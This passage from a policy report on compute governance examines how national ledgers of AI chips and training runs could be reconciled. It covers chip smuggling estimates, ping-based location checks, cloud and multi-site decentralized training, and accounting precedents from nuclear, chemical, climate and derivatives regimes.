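| 10 million | 9.2 million | 0.8 million | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10.5 million | 9.2 million | 1.3 million | 4.0 × 10^27 FLOP |

The unexplained stock could be more than four times as large in the last case as in the first. An inspector could still tell that some chips were missing, but not whether the number was worrying. Epoch AI gives most of its estimates a margin of 1.5 times in either direction, which would put production between 6.7 million and 15 million chips. At the low end, countries would have declared 2.5 million more chips than anyone had made.

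Small differences in timing have similar effects. If the production figure is for the end of December and the declarations are for the end of November, a stock growing 3.3-fold a year produces a gap of about 0.9 million chips, even if no one hides any. Failing to record retired chips also widens the gap. Double counting narrows it and can hide missing chips completely, as in the earlier example of chips in three ledgers.

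Ruling out a single hidden run this way is nearly impossible. The 32,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP are 0.3% of a stock of 10 million, so the balance as a whole would have to be accurate to within 0.3%. With a stock of 40 million, it would have to be accurate to within 0.08%. A worldwide balance can reveal large losses, but finding one run requires compute accounting at individual sites.

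Official records could reduce much of the error. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, while outsiders have to estimate the number from its revenue. Only a handful of companies design most of the world's AI chips, and if they reported serial numbers to a register, the count of chips produced could be nearly exact. Declarations from thousands of owners would be harder to get right.

### Chips smuggled to China

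The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there through other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, an author of a 2026 report on tracking AI chips from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

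Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 466,000 smuggled chips for the same two years, or 660,000 H100-equivalents, since many were faster than an H100. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The researchers combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, they added up the chips that indictments and journalists alleged had left legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations, for chips that never reached China and, above all, for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gave 700,000.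 The combined median is a weighted blend of the two.

The agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on guesses about undetected smuggling. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg, with 50% or 90% of it possibly hidden. If the known cases were all correct, the true total would be about 0.6 million if 50% were hidden (twice the known amount) and about 2.8 million if 90% were (ten times). Feldgoise treats the known schemes as a minimum. Epoch AI disagrees in principle, because some allegations may be false or overstated, but it is also almost certain that the real total is higher.

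The median is about 3% of the world's stock, much less than the 8% missing in the invented example. A worldwide balance with a 5% error would not reveal smuggling on that scale, even though the same chips would make up roughly a third of all AI computing power in China. Adding them to the chips that Chinese companies own legally would raise China's share of the world's stock from just over 5% to about 8%.

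If all 660,000 H100-equivalents worked together for 90 days, they could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. But they are spread among many buyers. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and occasionally 2,000 or more, so the total is weak evidence of whether anyone in China has assembled enough smuggled chips for one very large run.

A balance works better for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean compute provider with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The missing chips, about 50,000, are 37% of the imports, far more than a counting error would normally explain. The balance doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none reached China.

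### Verifying where a chip is

CSET's researchers assessed five ways to check whether exported chips are still where their owners say they are: physical inspections, inspections of chips that owners mail in, video inspections, software inventories and electronic location checks. They judged only physical inspections and one electronic method, based on "pings", to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

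In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, China, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip also has to prove its identity, or another device closer to the server could answer in its place.

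Feldgoise and colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and ping-based checks. Physical inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and Feldgoise says ping-based checks have serious limitations. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips.

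Such checks could keep a ledger's location entries up to date between inspections. If the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips had been enrolled in such a scheme and had stopped responding, officials would have had a lead much sooner. But a chip may also fail to respond because it is broken, switched off or still in its box. The checks also verify only enrolled chips. In the invented balance, they could confirm the 9.2 million declared chips and still miss the other 0.8 million, unless manufacturers had enrolled every chip at the factory.

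Confirming a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it or whether it is training anything, so these checks can't replace a register of training runs.

### Why the balance needs every country's figures

In the invented example, every country declared its chips. If a country with 1 million H100-equivalents kept no ledger, the unexplained stock would rise from 0.8 million to 1.8 million. Researchers could estimate that country's holdings from outside, but with a margin of error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the estimate would range from about 0.7 million to 1.5 million. That range is about 0.8 million wide, as large as the original gap.

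A country that holds few chips adds little to the world total, but it may still matter as a transit point. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that is visible only when the two countries' records are compared.

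False labels could explain much of the difference. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (October 2026) reported that someone had declared servers from one Asian country as electric components before sending them on to another. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, which gives smugglers there a reason to mislabel them. Importers in China have less reason to do so, because selling the chips is legal there. Some of the difference may also have innocent causes. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they sent them, and not every server contains AI chips. Customs officers in both countries would have to compare individual shipments to find out.

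## Rented chips abroad and training split between countries

Customs records can reveal chips that crossed a border, but a developer can rent chips abroad over the internet without moving them. It can also split one training run between several sites, possibly in different countries. Both practices are legal and ordinary, but each country's records may then cover only part of the developer's computing.

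### Where the cloud companies have AI chips

The OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, says in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country has sufficient data on its own AI computing capacity. It later published *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, in which Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues fill part of this gap with a method that requires no legal powers. Large cloud companies divide their data centres into regions, each a cluster of connected facilities, and tell customers which chips they can rent in each one. The researchers collect this information and count the regions in each country.

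The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot that covered six public cloud providers and found 187 regions in 39 economies. OECD members had 101 of the regions. Thirteen members had chips suitable for training advanced models, four had only chips suitable for running finished ones, and the rest had no AI chips in the public cloud.

The OECD has since automated the count. Its *AI compute* describes software that queries the public interfaces of seven providers and records the chips on offer in each availability zone, a smaller unit within a region. Each zone is graded by its best chip, and a zone with a few old A100s gets the same grade as one with thousands of far faster B300s. Providers don't disclose how many chips they have, and the count leaves out private clusters, which include some of the largest sites in the world. It therefore can't serve as a chip ledger, but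 it does show which countries would need one.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three levels of sovereignty: the location of the data centre, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. The paper surveys nine providers with about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

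The ownership figures, from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, look very different from the figures by location:

| | AI hubs on its territory | AI hubs its companies own |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for owners, all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Other countries | 57 | not surveyed |
| Total | 132 | 132 |

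Of the 132 hubs, American companies must own at least 61 outside the United States, and Chinese companies at least 17 outside China. A ledger by location would therefore assign at least 78 hubs, or 59%, to a different country than a ledger by owner would. The third level, where the chips come from, matters less for assigning them to a country, because Nvidia supplies most of them and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority. It mainly shows which governments could ask for production records.

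Hubs vary widely in size, however, and the biggest are in the United States. Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have ended up give the United States about 72% of AI computing power, China about 10%, and all other countries the remaining 18%. Most of the chips located outside their owner's country must be in that 18%. With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that share is about 3.6 million, enough for more than 100 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

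The number of host countries may keep growing. Bahrain, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had 16 cloud regions between them in early 2026, up from seven in 2021, according to S&P Global (2026). Not every new region has AI chips, but each gives a provider a place to install them.

Evidence on who rents the chips is much thinner. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that developers in countries without data centres often rent from American or Chinese companies. It mentions one deal in which an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, the Singaporean provider with data centres in Malaysia, involves two countries even without counting those of its customers. The OECD and Oxford counts cover only the supply of chips, so they can't show how much of the 18% is used by foreign developers, or how many chips foreign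 developers rent inside the United States, which could easily be the larger amount.

### Which governments can claim a data centre

A state can claim authority over a data centre because it is on the state's territory or because one of the state's companies operates it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often states could make the second claim about data centres abroad. They compiled 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States.

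| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| Other, or not identified | 74% | 47% | 44% |

The researchers use investment as a rough stand-in for computing capacity, so the second column of figures matters more than the first. They could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the investment. Without those projects, the American share of investment would be 75%. The data comes from public announcements through the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers warn that it probably underestimates Chinese operators.

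A US reporting duty that covered American territory and American operators abroad would reach roughly 76% to 85% of the world's computing capacity. The lower figure uses an estimate, cited by Richardson and colleagues, that 54% of that capacity is in the United States, and assumes that American companies operate 48% of the rest. The higher figure keeps that assumption but uses Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI chips are in the United States. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because much of the capacity outside the United States is in China, where the dataset is weakest.

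So computing abroad is often within reach of two governments, the host's and the operator's, though at present neither usually keeps a ledger.

The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, but these legal claims don't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues point out that the result depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. A host country may object when a foreign government collects records about a data centre on its territory, especially if the host's own ministries use the data centre.

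### What a compute provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a regulator could learn from the usage logs that cloud companies keep for billing. It compares cloud companies to banks and airlines, which already check identities and keep records for governments.

A provider knows who pays and has basic technical data on how the customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to work out how much compute a job consumed and whether it was a large training run or a model answering users. Measuring the compute is easier than classifying the job, and they list reliable classification as an open problem if a customer tries to disguise its work.

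The provider can't tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing", which protects data even from the machine's owner, might one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. A compute register doesn't need these facts, though, and the provider can already supply most of an entry: the customer, the dates, the site, the number of chips and an estimate of the FLOP.

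A cloud provider can account only for the computing done on its own chips. Large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several providers at once, so even a perfectly accurate record from one provider gives only a minimum for the developer's total, which the developer alone knows. If two providers each log a large training job for the same developer, neither can tell from its own data whether the jobs belong to one run or two. A state that collects records only from the data centres on its territory has the same problem.

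Providers could fill the gap by sharing information. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government programme in which cloud companies compare records of large customers. An American programme could cover the foreign sites of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it would not automatically include a provider from Singapore or the Emirates. Heim and colleagues similarly think their own scheme can succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight. They also expect foreign governments to worry about privacy, and American providers to worry about losing foreign customers.

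### How training works over slow connections

Rented chips are usually together in one place. Splitting a run between distant sites is harder, because the chips have to exchange results throughout training, ordinarily after every small adjustment to the model. The usual software assumes delays of a few millionths of a second and links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora*, a report from the company Pluralis Research.

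A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections with the ordinary method would take roughly 5,000 years, because the run needs about 235,000 updates and each would take about eight days to transmit.

The main remedy is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the data for many steps. The site then sends only the overall change in its copy. If θ is the last shared version and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies at M sites, the average change is:

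Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

The software uses Δ to update the shared version, and every site continues training from that version. In the original tests, sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces the traffic 500-fold.

Developers can also make each message smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each number sent needed 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the 64 took 896 bits, 146 times less than the 131,072 bits needed to send all 4,096 at 32 bits each. The software saved whatever it left out and added it to later messages. Participants exchanged results every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent everything after every step.

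Pluralis split the model itself into seven groups of layers. Each machine held one group and passed compressed results to a machine holding the next, so no machine needed enough memory for the whole model.

These methods make training less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from earlier tests that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need about six times as many FLOP as a run at one site to produce an equally good model. Anyone using a compute threshold to judge models' abilities would then overestimate those of models trained across many sites.

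### One company with several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of split training: large cloud companies linking their own clusters, and communities training models over the internet. The two use overlapping techniques but raise largely different record-keeping problems.

Companies split runs mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centres (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*), and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join sites in different regions. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, quoted by Transformer, said Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre.

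Smaller customers can now rent such a setup. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster. A signal takes about 0.4 milliseconds to cover that distance in optical fibre, roughly a hundred times the delay inside a data centre.

Google has published the most detailed tests. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), describes a method in which groups of chips train independently and a central program merges their results without waiting for slow or broken groups. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed as well as models trained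 the ordinary way. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% under the ordinary method.

Douillard and colleagues also added spare chips from other locations partway through a run, and successfully mixed older and newer chips. When they quadrupled the number of groups for part of the run, training finished 38% sooner. A run like this has no fixed list of sites, so a register entry with a single location would be wrong. The register would need the FLOP from each site, which the company can take from its own logs.

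The models in these tests are small, but companies have probably split much larger runs. Transformer notes that Google trained its first Gemini model at several data centres, though it is unclear how many or how far apart they were. Epoch AI describes the model's largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, as similar in scale to a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If Ultra was trained at several sites, a multi-site run passed the EU's current threshold as early as 2023.

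None of this necessarily leaves a gap in the records. Google's four test regions were all in the United States, so one national ledger could record the whole run. If a company used its own sites in two countries, the national records might count some compute twice or miss some, as in the earlier invented examples, but the company would still have a complete record that its home government could request. Companies may not need many more sites soon. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart would be feasible, but predicts that developers will build single sites of several gigawatts first.

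### Many owners on the internet

In the other kind of split training, people and small companies who may never have met contribute their machines. The published runs include:

| Run | Participants | Model and data | Training compute | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | training 82% of the time |
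| Covenant-72B | about 17 at a time, open to anyone | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | training 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines over 40 days, open to anyone | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 63% of the output of H100s in a data centre, for equal computing power |

The compute figures come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. The efficiency figures can't be compared with each other or with the 20% to 60% utilisation mentioned earlier. For Covenant-72B, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were training 94.5% of the time. The chips may still have run well below their peak speed during those 20 minutes. The 63% for Pluralis-8B is a stricter measure because it includes the effects of weak machines, slow links and owners who left. Machines joined that run 669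 times and left 607 times.

Participants in Covenant-72B had to provide at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre chips, and earned rewards through a blockchain, so "volunteers" is a slightly misleading word for them. Pluralis relied mostly on consumer graphics cards.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. It scored 67.1% on a common test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as many tokens. But Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, and Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's data.

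Developers seldom publish the compute of their newest models, so the single-site runs of 2026 are best judged by the capacity of their sites. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale cluster behind Meta's Muse models. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 6,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

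A regulator could easily learn the size of these open runs, because their organisers publish the number of parameters and tokens. Identifying the participants would be harder. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 over the whole run, but an identity on the blockchain can change owners, so the true number may be higher. The rules on who has to report are also poorly suited to these runs. In the Pluralis run, no participant ever had the complete model, and thousands of such machines could belong to people in dozens of countries. But Pluralis ran the service that admitted new machines, so a government could have asked the company about the run.

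### How soon split training could matter

The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about split training were overstated. Even with training spread across many sites, only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts. In a very large run, each site would still be hard to hide, as would the construction work for the cables between sites.

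Their argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous clusters. It is strong for the most powerful models but weaker for those just behind them, because developers can now build very capable models with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models show.

Reinforcement learning may also make training easier to split. Much of the computing goes into producing the model's attempts at problems. Scattered machines can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they need much less contact with the machines that update it. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Producing the attempts took about four times as much compute as learning from them. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in Transformer that the effects of the shift to reinforcement learning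 were highly uncertain.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organisers would have to find enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

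Internet training runs are much closer to a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP than to the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the threshold, or about a year of growth at the earlier pace. But the latest increase was far smaller. By the same formula, Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times the compute of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter internet run from 2025. A government that adopts a threshold of 10^25 should probably expect an internet run to cross it within a few years, and should decide beforehand who has to report it.

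Rented chips matter far more for ledgers today than runs like Covenant-72B. About 3.6 million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China, roughly 10,000 times the computing power that took part in Covenant-72B at any one time. Governments could record many of these chips in a ledger by requiring operators to report their large customers at home and abroad, with a run number that the developer also uses in its own entry. These entries would also cover most runs that a company splits between countries, because the sites large enough for them belong mainly to the same few operators.

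## Records from other fields in which national figures are added up

Even if a compute provider and a developer report a run under the same number, someone has to match the two entries, often across a border. Officials have done this kind of work for decades with uranium, industrial chemicals, greenhouse gases, financial contracts and bank loans. Their results give a rough idea of how well national compute ledgers would add up.

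### Nuclear material

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), part of the United Nations system. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that each of these states must set up its own accounting system. Plant operators report to a national authority, the authority reports to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with the material in the plants. In 2024 the IAEA covered 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

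Operators divide their plants into material balance areas, where they measure everything that comes in or goes out. At the end of each period they take stock and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, sends out 7,900 and finds 560 at the final stocktaking. The formula gives 40 kilograms unaccounted for. Someone could have stolen them, but a plant that measures its arrivals to within 1% can be wrong by 80 kilograms through measurement error alone. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. In a large plant that handles powders and liquids, inspectors can't rule out a serious theft from the books alone, so they also rely on cameras, seals and samples.

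For 2019, IAEA (2020) reported biased or poor measurements, or poor bookkeeping, in 21 balance areas with statistically significant unexplained differences or trends. The agency still found no sign that anyone had diverted material. It also judged that in 20 states with at least one inspected plant, the national authority had little ability to check operators' figures before passing them on.

Shipments need a further check because material that leaves one area should arrive in another. Gilligan, Snow and colleagues (2016) reported in *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, published by the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that the IAEA received records of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of them transfers. The agency's software could match about 95% of transfers within a country but only 25% of those between countries. If one transfer in ten crossed a border,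 staff would have had to handle about 37,500 foreign transfers manually each year but only 22,500 domestic ones, even though there were nine times as many domestic transfers.

Records of a transfer can fail to match even when no uranium is missing, for example because the receiver renamed the batch or entered its own weight instead of the shipper's. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that receivers first repeat the shipper's batch name and weight, then file any correction. States with nuclear weapons report some transfers voluntarily, so one side may report a shipment that the other leaves out. At a workshop in 2016, officials also discussed unusual cases, such as a ship that broke down and returned home after the sender had reported the export. Some transfers remain unmatched for years or even decades.

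All these checks start from declared material. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors found its declared material in order. The IAEA has since gained wider rights of access in states that agree to them. A few small gaps remain. In 2025 the IAEA counted three treaty members without nuclear weapons that had no full inspection agreement in force, compared with ten at the end of 2019. Some states with very little material still use an older agreement that doesn't require them to file an opening list.

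Even a precise entry is of little use once inspectors lose access. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can't establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites or visit an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without reports and access, the agency couldn't rule out diversion of the material.

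### Chemicals

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states. Its treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, from agents with hardly any use except as weapons (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in large amounts (Schedule 3). For Schedules 2 and 3, each state declares every year how much of each chemical it exported to and imported from every other country. OPCW staff compare the two sides' figures and write to the states concerned if the difference exceeds the treaty's threshold for that chemical.

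OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between member states in 2023, 26 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Of the 807 transfers above the threshold, 567 (70%) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states.

The 70% is a share of transfers, not of tonnes, so a large shipment with a modest error counts as much as one that a state never declared. Many of the causes in OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) are clerical, and most have a close equivalent for compute:

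| Cause of a chemical mismatch | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries | One state converts chips at their 8-bit speed, another at their 16-bit speed |
| A shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, so the figures differ in both years | The exporter counts chips when it sells them, the importer when it installs them |
| One state enters the weight of a whole mixture, another only the listed chemical in it | One state counts servers, another the eight chips in each server |
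| One state declares mixtures above a concentration of 10%, another above 30% | One state includes gaming chips, another only data-centre chips |
| The exporter names a country that the goods only passed through | The exporter names the reseller's country, and the chips travel on |

Another of the OPCW's examples resembles the split training run described earlier. Country A applies the one-tonne threshold for a chemical to each company instead of to the country as a whole, and declares exports of 1.2 tonnes to country B. Country B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. The declarations differ because the other 1.4 tonnes came from companies that each stayed below the threshold, so A's law didn't require them to declare their exports.

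The OPCW can't easily trace such differences itself, because states send it only a yearly total for each chemical and trading partner. The totals can reveal a difference but not the shipment that caused it, so each state has to search its own files. The IAEA receives individual transactions and can see which one has no matching record. A chip register that collected only yearly national totals would have the same difficulty as the OPCW in tracing differences.

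The treaty's members also had no agreed definitions of "import" and "export" for its first eleven years. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008) define both as physical movement between states and exclude countries that the goods only pass through. The guidelines are voluntary, and states that follow them can still make typing errors or report late. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities met the deadline.

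The record for Schedule 1 is much better. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and in 28 cases both sides had notified the OPCW and declared the transfer. The treaty requires both states to give advance notice of these transfers, and there are so few that officials can check each one. Very large training runs are also few, so Schedule 1 is a more hopeful precedent for them than the 70% figure. It's a weaker precedent for chips, which companies sell by the million.

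A state can also submit a false or incomplete declaration. The OPCW had been trying to clarify Syria's since 2014, but it could establish the full extent of the Syrian programme only after the government fell in December 2024. But states do trust the organisation with secrets. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons appears in its reports only as "a State Party", because it asked not to be named.

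### Greenhouse gases

States mostly calculate their greenhouse gas emissions rather than measure them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, publishes a common manual of methods. The basic formula is:

emissions = activity × emission factor

Burning a tonne of hard coal releases roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes records about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in its national emissions inventory. States send their inventories to the UN's climate secretariat, and teams of experts from other countries review them. All states count emissions by location, so a factory in Poland has its emissions recorded in Poland's inventory whoever owns it, and adding up the inventories doesn't count them twice.

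Ships and aircraft don't fit this rule. A Greek company may own a ship that sails under Panama's flag, buys fuel in Singapore and carries Chinese goods to Germany. In the 1990s, negotiators considered eight options for dealing with such emissions, including assigning them to the country that sold the fuel, the operator's country or the destination, but couldn't agree on how to divide them. Countries therefore report fuel sold for international journeys on a separate line, outside their national totals, and a world total includes both. Compute registers could do the same with a training run that several countries claim, or that no country claims, by counting it towards the world total but not towards any country's.

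Trade in emission cuts created another risk of double counting. Under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, one country can pay for a reduction in another and count it towards its own climate target. Suppose the seller would have emitted 50 million tonnes, cuts this to 49 million and sells the reduction to a buyer that emits 40 million. If the buyer subtracts the million tonnes and the seller does nothing, their accounts add up to 49 + 39 = 88 million, although the two countries emitted 89 million. The seller must therefore add the million tonnes back, which brings the total to 50 + 39 = 89 million. Negotiators call this a corresponding adjustment. Countries make it in the accounts they use to judge progress towards their targets, but not in their inventories of physical emissions.

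Compute registers could use paired entries in the same way when companies in several countries use the same teacher model. Each country could count the teacher's compute toward its own threshold, while a world total would subtract all but one of the entries. But a corresponding adjustment works only if both governments record the same transaction, so each traded reduction needs an identifier, and each teacher model would need one too.

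Even with a common manual, the sum of the national inventories for forests and other land differs from global scientific models by several billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Much of the difference comes from definitions, since national inventories generally treat all the carbon that managed forests absorb as a result of human activity, while the models attribute only part of it to people. The four totals for Northlake's second project differed for a similar reason, because the boundary was different under each set of rules.

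### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Banks and companies agree many derivatives privately ("over the counter", or OTC) instead of on an exchange. During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to find out who owed what to whom. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, then agreed that firms should report all OTC derivatives to central stores of records called trade repositories. *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) describes this agreement. Its publisher, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators.

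FSB (2014) counted 25 repositories in 11 jurisdictions as of September 2014. Some were operating and others had only been announced. Regulators had a great deal of data but no overall view of the market.

Adding up the totals from separate repositories of financial contracts can give the wrong figure for what banks owe one another. Suppose bank X owes bank Y $100 million on a contract recorded in a London repository, and Y owes X $90 million on a contract recorded in one in New York. If the banks may offset the two, X owes only $10 million, but the repositories' totals add up to $190 million. If the banks also report a third contract in both cities, the sum includes it twice. To find the correct figure, someone has to see the individual contracts and recognise when the same banks or the same contract appear in both places.

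The FSB compared three ways of doing this:

- a central database that collects the records from every repository;
- a federated system, in which the records stay in the repositories and a central service lets authorities search them as if they were in one place;
- do-it-yourself aggregation, in which each authority collects raw data from the repositories and combines it.

The FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* found the first two options "highly preferable" to the third, according to a summary by Lovegrove (2014). This counts against the idea that any state could gather other states' compute records and add them up itself. But derivatives are much harder to add up than training runs, because firms sign and change huge numbers of contracts, and contracts that offset each other have to be accounted for. One official could track a few dozen large training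 runs in a spreadsheet. The FSB's finding applies better to chips, though even for chips it leaves open a federated system that doesn't hold all the secret records in one place.

The OTC Space's *Feedback to The FSB on Their Data Aggregation Consultation* quotes a trade association, the FOA, which wanted the FSB to define the purpose of global aggregation before choosing a mechanism. The same objection applies to compute, because each purpose requires different entries.

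Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014) explains that the FSB also wanted to settle the legal changes, governance and costs before launching a formal project. But the FSB advised against waiting for global identifiers. Legal changes would matter for compute too, because the California and Illinois laws don't state a route for sharing reports abroad.

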